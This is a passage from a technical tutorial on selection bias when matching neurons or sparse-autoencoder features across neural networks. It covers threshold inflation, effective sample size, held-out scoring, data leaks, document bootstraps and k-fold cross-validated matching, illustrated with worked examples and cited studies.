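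Exact copies are an exception to the rule about ties. If two units in network B do nearly the same thing, they are equally similar to the unit in A, but their errors are also nearly identical, so choosing the higher score adds little inflation. Smith and Winkler's article, as Ben-Haim reproduces it, gives an example with two options of equal value, whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the estimates are independent, the chosen estimate is too high 75% of the time. If they always err together, it is too high 50% of the time and the bias is gone. For normally distributed errors, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 reduces the inflation from an exact tie from 0.56 to 0.18 standard errors. Ties therefore inflate scores more when the candidates resemble the unit equally well but in different ways.

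### The bias from a threshold

Reporting only the pairs that pass a threshold also raises the average score, even if each unit has only one candidate. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved this in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* for the magnitude of any unbiased estimate with normal errors. The bias is positive at every threshold, grows with the threshold and the standard error, and shrinks as the true effect grows.

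For a pair with true similarity ρ, standard error *s* and threshold *t*, the average score of the pairs that pass is

$$\rho + s\,\frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}, \qquad a = \frac{t-\rho}{s}$$

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area to its left. At *n* = 150 and a threshold of 0.5, this gives:

| True similarity | Share that passes | Average score of those that pass | Inflation |
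|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 7% | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 0.45 | 22% | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 97% | 0.60 | 0.003 |

All four groups have nearly the same average score, although their true similarities range from 0.40 to 0.60. A mean score among matched pairs that is just above the threshold is therefore poor evidence of their true similarity.

Error bars do not solve the problem. Van Zwet and Cator also proved that if an estimate had a 50% chance or less of reaching significance, the usual 95% confidence interval around a significant result contains the true value less than 95% of the time.

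The threshold can bias the match rate as well as the scores. Errors move some pairs above the threshold and others below it, and these effects cancel only if equally many pairs lie on either side. For example, if 2,500 pairs are fixed in advance, and 500 have a true similarity of 0.6 while 2,000 have 0.45, the true match rate at a threshold of 0.5 is 20%. With *n* = 150, about 486 of the pairs at 0.6 and 442 of the pairs at 0.45 pass, so the measured rate is 37%. Low scores usually outnumber high ones in matching studies, so this error also tends to inflate the match rate.

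### A match rate of 60% that should be 5%

Searching for partners and then applying a threshold to their scores can produce a much larger error. Suppose networks A and B each have 10,000 units. In A, 500 units have a true counterpart in B with a similarity of 0.6, and the other 9,500 are unrelated to anything in B. A researcher pairs each unit in A with its best match in B and counts every pair that scores above 0.3 as a match. The correct match rate is 5%.

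Assume first that *n* = 150. One unrelated candidate has to exceed 0.3 by chance. For normal activations, the exact distribution of a chance correlation is known: *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives its square as a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (*n* − 2)/2. The probability of a correlation above 0.3 is then 0.000096, or about 1 in 10,400. That is a very strict test for one candidate, but each unit has 10,000 of them. The chance that at least one passes is

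$$1-(1-0.000096)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.62$$

About 5,900 of the 9,500 unrelated units therefore have a partner above 0.3. The 500 real counterparts also pass, because a true similarity of 0.6 almost never produces a measured value below 0.3 with 150 inputs. In total, about 6,400 units pass, so the match rate is 64%. Fisher's transformation, which is slightly inaccurate this far into the tail, gives 60%.

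Suppose the researcher keeps the same pairs but scores them on 150 new inputs. Each of the 9,500 unrelated pairs now has one chance to pass instead of 10,000, so we expect about one to pass (9,500 × 0.000096). The 500 counterparts pass again, and the held-out match rate is 5%.

With *n* = 1,000, a chance correlation above 0.3 is so improbable that no unrelated unit would find one even among 10,000 candidates. Both methods then give 5%. The change between these sample sizes is abrupt:

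| *n* | Match rate, same data | Match rate, held-out | Average score, same data | Average score, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 5% | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 150 | 64% | 5% | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 12% | 5% | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 5% | 5% | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 5% | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Hero and Rajaratnam (2011), in *Large Scale Correlation Screening*, describe this jump as a phase transition. As the threshold drops below a critical value, the number of discoveries increases suddenly, even among unrelated variables. The critical value is close to the best score expected by chance. In this example the two are equal at about *n* = 158, where the expected best score of an unrelated unit is 0.3.

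The last two columns of the table show that at *n* = 1,000 the match rate is correct, but the average score is still about five times too high. Selection raises the average even when the increases are too small to push any pair past the cut-off. If many scores lie just below the cut-off, selection can instead badly inflate the match rate while the average stays nearly right.

The example is deliberately unfavourable. It uses few inputs and a low threshold, and it assumes that the 9,500 units have no similarity to any candidate. Real units often have some genuine similarity to units that do quite different things, and scoring on new inputs does not remove this similarity.

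### Why the token count overstates *n*

Most matching studies use more than 150 inputs, but the problem can arise even with a million tokens, because *n* in these formulas is the effective sample size, the number of independent inputs that would give the same precision as the actual, correlated ones. Neighbouring tokens are correlated because they share a topic, an author and often a sentence, and neighbouring positions in an image are correlated because they show overlapping patches.

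Brain researchers have the same difficulty with successive scans. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, correlated the activity of one brain region in one person with 114 regions in a different person. Since the two brains had no connection, about 5% of the correlations should have been significant. A test that treated the time points as independent found about 35% significant, and one that corrected for their dependence found 2.6%.

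For two unrelated series of *N* values, one of the established corrections is

$$n = \frac{N}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{N-k}{N}\,a_k b_k}$$

where *aₖ* is the correlation of the first unit's activation with its own activation *k* tokens later, and *bₖ* is the same for the second unit. Only the products count. If one of the units varies independently from token to token, the other's persistence does no harm.

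Suppose the correlation between a unit's activations shrinks by a constant factor with each token of distance. If neighbouring activations correlate at 0.5 in both units, the effective sample size is 60% of the token count, and if they correlate at 0.9, it is about 10%. Such short-range dependence matters little in a study with a million tokens, because 100,000 independent inputs are plenty.

Dependence that lasts for a whole document can cost more. A unit that responds to legal language will be active throughout a contract and silent throughout a recipe. If documents have *m* tokens each, and two tokens from the same document correlate at *a* in one unit and *b* in the other, whatever their distance, the formula becomes

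$$n = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\,ab}$$

With documents of 1,000 tokens, a million tokens have the precision of about 91,000 independent ones if the correlations are 0.1, and 11,000 if they are 0.3. When both units have one constant value per document, *n* is the number of documents, here 1,000, and the best of 10,000 unrelated candidates would score 0.12 instead of 0.004.

A researcher can estimate *n* from the recordings. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* describes a method that computes the variance of the correlation from each series' covariance with its own later values, then sets *n* to one plus the inverse of that variance. Covariance estimates at long time lags are noisy, so Afyouni and colleagues cut them off or scale them down. They also warn that such corrections assume unrelated series and fail for pairs with a real correlation,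 so they built a more general estimator for those pairs. The simpler formula is right for the best chance score, because that score comes from unrelated pairs.

### Rare features

SAE features cause a different problem because they can fire on very few tokens. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matches features by Pearson correlation and notes that every input has equal weight, including those on which a feature is zero. A feature that fires on 10 of a million tokens has only about 10 informative tokens, despite the large sample.

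If a feature and its true counterpart each fire on about ten tokens per million, always with the same strength, and would share 60% of those tokens in unlimited text, their true correlation is about 0.6. In a given sample of a million tokens, they might share four, six or eight, and the standard error of the measured correlation is about 0.13. The standard error formula for a million independent, normally distributed inputs would give 0.0006, which is about 200 times too small.

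Chance matches also look different when features fire rarely. If two unrelated features each fire on ten random tokens in a million, a single shared token produces a correlation of 0.1. A given candidate has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a token, so with 10,000 such candidates, 63% of features have at least one partner that scores 0.1 or more. The normal formula predicts a best score of 0.004 if *n* is a million, which is far too low because only a few tokens matter, and setting *n* to ten raises the prediction to about 0.9, far too high given how seldom two rare features fire together.

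The standard error of these chance correlations is 0.001, as expected for a million tokens. The normal approximation fails because the errors are nearly always close to zero but very occasionally huge, and a search through thousands of candidates picks out the huge ones. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the asymptotic distributions of coherence* (2014) examines when the standard results for the largest correlation hold, and Fan and colleagues cite it to warn that those results require data without heavy tails.

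Chance overlaps inflate match scores more when activations are uneven. Suppose each feature fires ten times, once with strength 10 and nine times with strength 1. If two unrelated features happen to fire most strongly on the same token, they correlate at 0.92. With 10,000 candidates and a million tokens, about 1 feature in 100 would have such a partner, and the pair would pass any threshold in common use.

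van Hasselt quotes a limit on the bias of a maximum that does not depend on the shape of the errors. For *M* equally noisy, unrelated candidates, the limit is √(*M* − 1) standard errors. With 10,000 candidates and a million independent tokens, the average chance score cannot exceed 0.1. This is far weaker than the 0.004 for normal errors, but it holds for any feature that fires at all. For rare features, the limit is reassuring only when there are many more tokens than candidates.

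A rare feature's firings can also be clustered. If a feature fires ten times, all in one article about beekeeping, the researcher has in effect observed it once, and any unit that happens to respond to that article may look like its counterpart. The number of separate documents in which a feature fires is a more cautious measure of the evidence than the number of tokens.

### Estimating the bias in advance

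A researcher can work out the likely inflation before computing any correlations. The calculation starts with the number of candidates that each unit will face, which is the size of a layer if the search stays within layers and the size of the whole network if it does not. Each number of candidates has a multiplier, the average maximum of that many standard normal values:

| Candidates *M* | Multiplier |
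|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

Dividing the multiplier by √*n* gives the expected best score of a unit without a counterpart. For any other unit with roughly normal errors, the average inflation is at most this large. If *n* is below about 100, Fisher's transformation gives a more accurate figure.

To protect a match rate, the threshold should lie clearly above this score. Adding 1 to the multiplier before dividing gives a threshold that only about 2% of unrelated units or fewer will pass by chance. Turned around, a threshold *t* needs an effective sample size of at least

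$$n \approx \left(\frac{\text{multiplier}+1}{t}\right)^2$$

For 10,000 candidates, this is about 270 at a threshold of 0.3 and about 100 at 0.5.

Suppose a study plans to use 2 million tokens in documents of 1,000 tokens and to search 100,000 candidates per unit. If a pilot sample suggests that tokens from the same document correlate at 0.2 in both units, the effective sample size is about 49,000 and the ceiling is 4.4/√49,000, or 0.02. Selection could then add at most about 0.02 to the average score of common units and would hardly affect a match rate at a threshold of 0.5. That threshold requires an *n* of about 120, so features that fire in fewer than about 120 separate documents need a separate check and a separate row in the table.

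Subtracting the ceiling from the measured scores would be a mistake, because the inflation differs from unit to unit. In the example with 150 inputs, subtracting the ceiling of 0.31 would roughly correct the scores of the 9,500 unrelated units, but it would also lower the 500 real matches from 0.6 to 0.29, below the threshold.

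## Scoring matches on held-out tokens

Researchers can use the best score expected by chance to estimate how large the inflation could be, but they need fresh text to correct the score of a particular pair. If they choose a pair on one set of documents and measure it on another, the sampling error that helped the pair get selected does not affect the new measurement. The new measurement has its own sampling error, which is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

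### The procedure

1. Split the text by document. Assign whole documents at random to a selection set or a scoring set, so that no document has tokens in both.
2. Remove duplicates across the split. If two documents are copies or near-copies, delete one or put both in the same set.
3. Make every choice on the selection set. This covers the pairs, but also which units to exclude as silent, which layers to compare, and which similarity measure and matching rule to use.
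4. Freeze the list of pairs and the threshold. If the search ranked candidates by absolute correlation, record the sign of each pair's correlation as well.
5. Measure each frozen pair on the scoring set, without searching again.
6. Report the average score and the match rate on both sets, with the differences.

Recording the sign matters because an unrelated pair scored by absolute correlation on *n* new inputs would average about 0.8/√*n*, not zero. If the researcher multiplies the new correlation by the recorded sign instead, the score has the correct average of zero.

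In the earlier example with 10,000 units and 150 inputs, the average score was 0.32 on the selection set and 0.03 on the held-out set. The difference, 0.29, estimates the selection inflation from searching the selection set alone. Searching all the text would produce less inflation, because scores computed on more text have smaller errors. If the selection set is half of the text, inflation for units without a counterpart is about 1.4 times what it would be in a search of all the text. Anyone who splits the original data to check a published match rate should allow for this difference.

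### What the held-out score estimates

The researcher chose the pair before looking at the scoring set, so the held-out score equals the pair's true similarity on average, apart from the slight bias of Pearson's correlation towards zero. On average, the score falls below the similarity of the best partner in the other network, because the partner chosen on the selection set is sometimes the wrong one.

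Take again the unit whose candidates B1, B2 and B3 have true similarities of 0.48, 0.45 and 0.20, and suppose the researcher could draw many selection sets of 150 independent inputs each. If the candidates' errors are independent, B2 beats B1 in about 37% of these sets, and B3 almost never wins. The averages are:

| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Score on the selection set | 0.503 |
| Held-out score | 0.469 |
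| True similarity of the chosen partner | 0.469 |
| True similarity of the best partner | 0.480 |

As an estimate of the best partner's similarity, the selection score is 0.023 too high and the held-out score 0.011 too low.

Van Hasselt proves that the held-out score, on average, never exceeds the best partner's true similarity. The average held-out score is a weighted average of the candidates' true similarities, where each weight is the candidate's chance of winning on the selection set. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest member, and it equals that member only if no worse candidate has a chance of winning. Since the selection score is never too low on average, the best partner's true similarity lies between the averages of the two scores that step 6 reports.

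The following table shows both errors for two candidates with independent errors, in standard errors of the selection set.

| Gap between true similarities | Chance of choosing the worse partner | Error of the selection score | Error of the held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | +0.56 | 0 |
| 1 | 24% | +0.20 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 8% | +0.05 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 2% | +0.01 | −0.05 |

With a gap of one standard error or more, the held-out score misses the best partner's similarity by more than the selection score does. Van Hasselt proved that such cases exist for every form of cross-validation. They don't justify returning to the selection score, because a matching study reports particular pairs, and the held-out score is right for those pairs. Reporting a match rate also means claiming that units are at least as similar as some threshold, and an estimate that tends to be too low makes this claim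 harder to support by accident.

No method can remove the remaining error in every case. For two normally distributed measurements, statisticians have proved that no estimator of the larger true value is unbiased for every pair of true values. Roughly, a reasonable estimate changes smoothly with the data, but the true maximum has a kink where one candidate overtakes the other, and nobody knows in advance where that kink is. Van Hasselt suggests computing both kinds of estimate and trusting them more when they agree. He advises against averaging them, because one may be nearly right while the other is far off.

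The selection score is most biased, and the held-out score least biased, when all the candidates are equally good. van Hasselt simulated 1,000 web advertisements with 100 visitors each, where every visitor had a 50% probability of clicking. The highest observed click rate overestimated the true rate by more than 15 percentage points. Choosing an advertisement using some visitors and measuring its click rate on others gave no bias, because every advertisement had the same true rate. The same reasoning applies to a unit without a counterpart, since all its candidates are about equally unrelated to it.

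The shortfall is largest for units with a real but weak counterpart. With 150 inputs and 10,000 unrelated candidates, a counterpart with a true similarity of 0.25 is selected only about a quarter of the time. In the other cases the frozen partner is an unrelated unit, so the held-out score averages about 0.06 overall. A low held-out score can therefore mean that the unit has no counterpart or that the selection set was too small to identify it.

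van Hasselt also conjectured a general limit on the shortfall and proved it for two candidates, where it is half of their combined standard error. In the example above, that limit is 0.045 and the actual shortfall 0.011. The general version is too loose for matching: with 10,000 unrelated candidates and 10,000 independent inputs, it would allow a shortfall of 1.

### The same method in reinforcement learning

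Cross-validation is based on choosing with one part of the data and measuring with another. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) introduced a version of this called the double estimator and applied it to Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from trial and error. The program keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation, and it updates an estimate using the highest one among the actions available next. That highest estimate is too high on average, for the same reason that a row maximum is. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to pick the action that looks best and the other to estimate its value, just as a selection set is used to pick a unit's partner and a scoring set to score the match.

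*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) also attributes the remaining error, a downward bias, to the double estimator sometimes selecting a variable that is not the true maximum. In one respect the problem is worse in reinforcement learning, where overestimation can persist throughout training because each estimate builds on other imperfect estimates (*Double Q-learning for Value-based*, 2025). A match score does not feed into later match scores, so selection inflates it only once.

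### Dividing the data

A small selection set leads to worse matches, and a small scoring set makes the similarity estimates imprecise. Suppose the text amounts to 400 independent inputs, and a unit has one counterpart with a true similarity of 0.3 among 10,000 unrelated candidates.

| Inputs for selection | Inputs for scoring | Chance of finding the counterpart | Standard error of its held-out score |
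|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | about 20% | 0.05 |
| 200 | 200 | about 70% | 0.06 |
| 300 | 100 | about 90% | 0.09 |

Here it pays to give selection the larger share. A missed counterpart costs nearly the whole score, while the loss of precision is moderate.

With more text, the best split between selection and scoring depends on how strongly the counterparts correlate. Finding a counterpart with a correlation of 0.5 among 10,000 unrelated candidates takes roughly 120 independent inputs to succeed in about 97% of samples. Measuring that correlation to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes about 900. For a correlation of 0.1, finding the counterpart takes about 3,400 inputs and measuring the correlation takes about 1,600. A study of strong matches can therefore use most of its text for scoring, while a study that looks for weak ones needs more for selection. An even split is good enough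 for both if each half has more than several thousand independent inputs.

Resolving near ties takes far more data but gains little. When the true similarities of B1 and B2 are 0.48 and 0.45, choosing B1 in 97% of samples would take about 4,800 inputs, and choosing B2 instead lowers the match's true similarity by only 0.03.

van Hasselt found no division that works best in general. In another simulation, the advertisements had click rates spread evenly between 2% and 5%. Using nearly all the data for measurement gave by far the worst estimate of the best rate when there were 30 advertisements, but almost the best when there were 3,000. With 3,000, many advertisements are nearly as good as the best one, so a wrong choice costs little. Matching a unit that has one real counterpart among thousands of unrelated units is the opposite case.

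A small scoring set can also bias the match rate, because noise pushes some pairs across the threshold even when the pairs are fixed in advance. In the earlier example, a true match rate of 20% came out as 37% on 150 inputs, and the same bias would arise if those inputs were a held-out scoring set. Holding out text removes the effect of the search, but only a larger scoring set reduces the effect of this noise.

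### Leaks between the sets

A leak occurs whenever the scoring text influences the choice of what to report. Leaks make the held-out score behave like the selection score, so a small difference between the two can mean either that selection inflated the score only slightly or that the split failed.

Splitting by token causes the most damaging leak, because it puts neighbouring tokens on opposite sides of the split. Suppose a million tokens come from 1,000 documents of equal length, and each unit's activations on any two tokens of the same document correlate at 0.3. If the researcher assigns alternate tokens to the selection and scoring sets, about 98% of an unrelated pair's sampling error on the selection set carries over to the scoring set. The best of 10,000 unrelated candidates would score about 0.037 on the selection set and 0.036 on the scoring set. With a split by document, the best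 candidate's held-out score would average zero. A researcher can detect this leak by repeating the analysis with a document split and checking whether the held-out scores fall.

Duplicate documents also preserve some of the inflation when one copy is used for selection and another for scoring. If 10% of the scoring documents are copies of selection documents, and the sets are equally large, about 10% of the inflation remains for units that fire often. The effect is larger for rare features, since a feature that responds to one software licence may fire only in copies of that licence. The typical sign is a group of rare features with very high held-out scores whose strongest activations fall on the same passage in both sets. Researchers can keep exact copies in the same set by assigning each document according to a hash, a number computed from its text, because identical texts have identical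 hashes. Finding near-copies, such as a news story that several sites have edited slightly, requires a separate search for long shared passages.

Filtering out silent units using all the data can inflate the match rate because the scoring data then affects which units count, even though a unit's firing rate carries no information about its partner. Suppose 1,000 features fire in the selection set but are so rare that each is expected to fire in only one scoring document. By chance, about 370 of them will not fire in the scoring set, so they have no correlation there. If 200 of the others pass the threshold, the match rate is 20% of the features that entered the procedure. A filter that requires activity in both sets removes the 370 and raises the rate to 32%. This leak shows up as a unit count that stays the same between the two sets when some rare features should have been silent in the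 scoring set. It is better to filter on the selection set alone and report the units without a score as a separate group.

Filtering units by similarity is much worse. Keeping only units whose best match has a similarity above 0.3 on all the text, then splitting the text, repeats the error shown in the brain-imaging demonstration, where random numbers appeared to reveal what people were looking at.

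Researchers can also leak information by tuning on the scoring set. Suppose 12 layers each have a true match rate of 20%, measured with a standard error of 2 percentage points and independent errors. The highest measured rate will be about 23% on average. Choosing the threshold, activation cut-off or similarity measure that scores best inflates the match rate in the same way. An unusual threshold such as 0.47 is a warning sign, as is a result for one layer without the results for its neighbours. Researchers should choose these settings on the selection set or report the results for every setting they tried.

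Reuse of the held-out set is the hardest leak for outsiders to detect. A researcher looks at the held-out scores, changes the matching rule, and scores again on the same documents. After several rounds, the researcher has partly chosen the method using the scoring set. Kriegeskorte and colleagues allow unlimited exploration of the first data set, as long as no part of the second goes through the cycle of exploration and confirmation more than once. To check for reuse, a researcher can score the same pairs on a third, unused set of documents. The sign of reuse is a held-out score that rose from version to version but falls on the new documents.

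One test can catch several of these leaks. The researcher pairs each document in network A's recordings with a different document of the same length in network B's, then runs the whole procedure, including the original splitting method. No real correspondence remains, so the held-out scores should average about zero. If they are clearly positive, information is leaking between the selection and scoring sets. Some units respond to a token's position, particularly the first in a text, and will still correlate, so the test should exclude the first position.

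### Intervals from whole documents

A held-out score still needs a confidence interval, again computed by resampling documents rather than individual tokens. In the million-token example, treating tokens as independent would make the interval for an unrelated pair about 9.5 times too narrow.

The document bootstrap avoids this. A researcher randomly draws as many documents as the scoring set contains, with replacement, and recalculates the score of each frozen pair on them. After repeating this perhaps 1,000 times, the researcher takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The researcher doesn't need to rerun the networks, because the correlation can be computed from six totals per document: the number of tokens, the sum of each unit's activations, the sum of each unit's squared activations, and the sum of the products of the two units' activations. The researcher should use the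 same draws for every pair, because one unusual document can shift many scores together, and the interval for an average or a match rate has to reflect that.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) combines this bootstrap with a separate selection set. It compares SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds and distributes each feature over several partners instead of one. Each feature has a weight, its share of the SAE's total squared activation. A transport plan assigns that weight to features of the other SAE at the lowest total cost, with a penalty that keeps the plan smooth. The cost per unit of weight is 0 for two features whose activations are always proportional and 2 for features that never fire together.

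Their main experiment uses five SAEs with 64 features each, trained on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model for simple children's stories. They evaluated the SAEs on 768 stories about animals and 768 about family, each cut to 128 tokens. The average cost was 1.028 for animals and 1.054 for family, so the SAEs matched slightly less well on the family stories.

The researchers used half of the documents to select the ten features that contributed most to the difference, then estimated those features' contributions on the other half. All ten held-out intervals exclude zero, and together the features account for 17% of the difference. Features associated with family words increased it, and features associated with punctuation, narrative and animals reduced it. Estimates from the selection half would have been too large on average, because the researchers chose the features for the size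 of their contributions there. The published table gives only the held-out estimates, so it does not show how much the estimates shrank.

They also used 384 held-out family stories to examine two features that both respond to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sends 98.75% of the first feature's weight to the second, but this makes up only 54.76% of the second's weight. A one-to-one matching would record a single match and would not show this asymmetry.

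The formulas for their intervals assume that the evaluation documents are independent draws from one population, and that the researchers chose what to report in advance or on separate data. If they had selected and estimated on the same half, the intervals would have been centred on inflated values, and resampling documents would not have corrected this. They also describe a stricter protocol for work on two topics. The researcher allots half of the permitted error rate to each topic, uses the results on one to decide what to test on the other, and corrects for the number of tests chosen.

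This protects the choice of features, but not the transport plan. Suvorikova and colleagues fit the plan to the same documents on which they measure its cost, and a plan fitted to noisy costs can fit the noise, much as a row maximum does. In their theory, they handle this by letting the number of documents grow while the number of features and the smoothing penalty stay fixed, so that the resulting bias shrinks faster than the width of the intervals. This argument is more convincing for their SAEs with 64 features than for those with 3,072 and 6,144. The strict procedure of this section would require fitting the plan on the selection set and measuring its cost on the scoring set.

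### When rare documents dominate

Suvorikova and colleagues tested their intervals on simulated documents, for which they knew the true values. They compared an SAE with three features to one with four, and calculated intervals for four quantities at once. Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which all four intervals contain the true values, and it should be 95%. In a second simulation, one document in 200 belonged to a type with a large effect on the results. The last column gives the probability that a sample contains at least one such document.

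| Documents in the sample | Coverage, no rare type | Coverage, rare type present | Chance of including the rare type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 94.5% | 27.5% | 27.4% |
| 256 | 94.5% | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| 1,024 | 95.5% | 92.5% | 99.4% |
| 4,096 | – | 93.5% | over 99.9% |

For the two smaller sample sizes, coverage is almost exactly the chance that a sample includes the rare type. Of the 200 samples of 64 documents, 145 contained no documents of the rare type, and the interval missed the true value in all 145. The bootstrap only redraws documents already in the sample, so a type missing from the sample is missing from every redraw. The resulting interval is narrow and wrong, with no indication of the error.

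A sample of *N* documents has probability (1 − *p*)^*N* of missing a type with frequency *p*. Reducing this to 5% takes about 3/*p* documents, or 600 for a type that makes up 0.5% of the text. This is a minimum, since coverage was still slightly low with 1,024 documents.

This is common for SAE features, because a feature may fire only in legal contracts or chess notation. Splitting the text also leaves each side with half as many such documents. Before trusting a pair's interval, a researcher should count the scoring documents in which either unit fires. If there are only two or three, reporting the count is more honest than reporting an interval.

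Intervals for real text had better coverage. When Suvorikova and colleagues treated their collections of TinyStories documents as the whole population and drew repeated samples from them, coverage was between 91.5% and 97.0%. But this tests only sampling from those collections, so it cannot detect whether a type of story is missing from all 768 documents.

### Separate articles for ranking and validation

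*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), another paper from November 2026, divides its text more finely. Delisle and Tan test whether the features that matter most to a model reappear in an SAE trained from another seed. They measure a feature's importance by how much the model's predictions worsen when they set the feature to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 random features. They trace this to a few extremely large activations that put most of the variance along a single direction, which each SAE rebuilds from different features. When they removed that direction before training, 73% of GPT-2's top 50 features had a counterpart.

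They divided Wikipedia articles that the SAEs had not trained on into six non-overlapping sets. These included about 65,000 tokens for calibration, 33,000 for ranking features by importance and 33,000 for validation. To compute intervals, they resampled the 75 ranking articles 1,000 times and ranked the features again each time, so the intervals include uncertainty about which features belong in the top 50. For GPT-2 with the direction removed, the interval is 69.5% to 78.5%.

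A further experiment on GPT-2 added a penalty on large activations during SAE training. It used one set of articles to decide which features were active enough to include, another for selection and a third for testing. The table gives the share of the top 50 features with a counterpart in another run.

| Penalty | Standard SAE, selection articles | Standard SAE, test articles | Direction removed, selection articles | Direction removed, test articles |
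|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 6.4% | 69.1% | 65.8% |
| 0.03 | 17.9% | 14.8% | 82.9% | 82.2% |
| 0.1 | 49.9% | 52.1% | 91.4% | 91.9% |
| 0.3 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 94.3% | 94.8% |

The selection articles give a higher rate in four cases, a lower rate in three and the same rate in one. Selection inflation would tend to raise the rate on the selection articles, but there is no reason to expect it here. Delisle and Tan match features by the angle between their directions in the trained weights, so the articles affect only which features enter the top 50, and noise in the importance ranking does not favour features that have a counterpart. The average importance of the top 50, however, would be too high if measured on the articles used for the ranking, because the ranking selects for high importance.

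The choice of tokens had a far larger effect than the choice of articles. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with ten seeds, leaving the first token of each text out of the ranking raised the share of top-50 features with a counterpart from 5.5% to 70%, without retraining. Researchers should make such an influential choice before they look at the scoring set.

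## Cross-validated matching and other ways to keep all the data

With a single split, a researcher can use each document either to choose partners or to score them. Cross-validated matching uses every document for both, at different times.

### K-fold matching

1. Assign whole documents at random to *K* folds of about equal size. Five is a common number.
2. Set one fold aside and compute the table of correlations on the other *K* − 1.
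3. Pair the units using that table, and make every other choice that depends on data there too.
4. Measure each pair on the fold set aside.
5. Do the same for each of the other folds, pairing the units afresh every time.
6. Average each unit's *K* scores. Then average over units, or count the units whose own average passes the threshold.

For the row-maximum rule, write *r*⁽⁻ᵏ⁾ for a correlation computed without fold *k* and *r*⁽ᵏ⁾ for one computed on fold *k* alone. The cross-validated score of unit *i* is

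$$\hat{s}_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r^{(k)}_{i,\,w_k},\qquad w_k=\arg\max_j\, r^{(-k)}_{ij}$$

where *wₖ* is the partner chosen without fold *k*. One-to-one matching works the same way, except that the training table determines the whole pairing at once.

The procedure needs *K* searches but only one pass over the text. For each fold, the researcher stores the number of tokens, each unit's sum and sum of squares, and a table of summed products, then adds the totals from any *K* − 1 folds to get a training table. With 10,000 units in each network, one table takes about 0.4 GB, so five folds need 2 GB. For the 98,304 neurons in Gurnee and colleagues' medium-sized models, each table would take 39 GB.

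The gain is largest when text is scarce. In the earlier example with 400 independent inputs and one counterpart at 0.3 among 10,000 unrelated candidates, an even split finds the counterpart about 70% of the time and scores it with a standard error of 0.06. Five-fold matching chooses partners on 320 inputs and finds the counterpart about 95% of the time. The five folds together cover all 400 inputs, so the standard error falls to about 0.05. Ten folds would find the counterpart about 97% of the time but require twice as many searches.

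Averaging each pair's scores before applying the threshold, as in step 6, can make the match rate much more accurate. For the earlier 2,500 fixed pairs, the true match rate at a threshold of 0.5 is 20%. With five folds of 150 inputs, averaging the folds' match rates gives 37%, because the scores in each small fold are noisy. Averaging each pair's five scores first gives 23%.

Rare features may not fire at all in some folds, which leaves their correlation undefined there. One solution is to join the held-out folds before computing the correlation. For each fold, the researcher takes the held-out activations of the partner chosen for that fold and standardises them with the mean and standard deviation from the training folds. The researcher then joins these activations into one series covering the whole text and correlates it with the unit's own activations, standardised in the same way.

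### One average over several lists of pairs

Five-fold matching produces five lists of pairs. If a unit's partner is B1 in three folds and B2 in two, its cross-validated score combines the similarities of both pairs and doesn't measure either one alone. With *K* folds, the overall average therefore estimates how well the matching procedure does when it selects pairs using (*K* − 1)/*K* of the text, rather than how good any particular list is.

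Most researchers also want a list of pairs to publish or use in later experiments. They can make one by running the search once more on all the text. Because this search uses more text, the partners it finds are usually at least as good as those from any fold. The cross-validated average therefore tends to slightly underestimate the list's average similarity. The scores from the final search were used to select the pairs, so they should not be reported as the list's measured quality.

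Many studies report the spread of the fold scores as an error bar, which understates the uncertainty. In five-fold matching, any two training sets have three of their four folds in common. If an unusual document in fold 3 leads the search to a poor partner, it can do so in every round except the one that leaves out fold 3. The fold scores then err together, and their spread doesn't show it. If each fold score has variance *v* and any two correlate at *c*, the variance of their average is

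$$\frac{v}{K}\,\bigl(1+(K-1)\,c\bigr)$$

whereas the usual calculation from the spread gives (*v*/*K*)(1 − *c*) on average. With five folds and a correlation of only 0.2, the true standard error is 1.5 times the calculated one. Estimating *c* from the same five scores isn't a way out. Statisticians have proved that no estimate of this variance from a single round of K-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution of the data.

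Resampling documents gives a better interval if the researcher assigns the folds first and draws documents with replacement within each fold. Drawing documents before splitting them would put copies of the same document on both sides of the split. Each resample should repeat the pairing as well as the scoring. If repeating the search 1,000 times takes too much compute, the researcher can keep the *K* lists fixed and resample only the scoring documents, but the interval then leaves out the uncertainty about which partners are best.

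### A study with two matching formulas

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) use five folds throughout. They ask whether superposition, the packing of several features into one neuron, makes two networks look less alike than they are. The effect can be large. If a neuron in one network mixes three independent features equally and a neuron in the other responds to only one of them, the two correlate at just 1/√3, or 0.58, even though both networks represent that feature. They therefore compare the match scores of neurons with those of SAE features, which they call latents.

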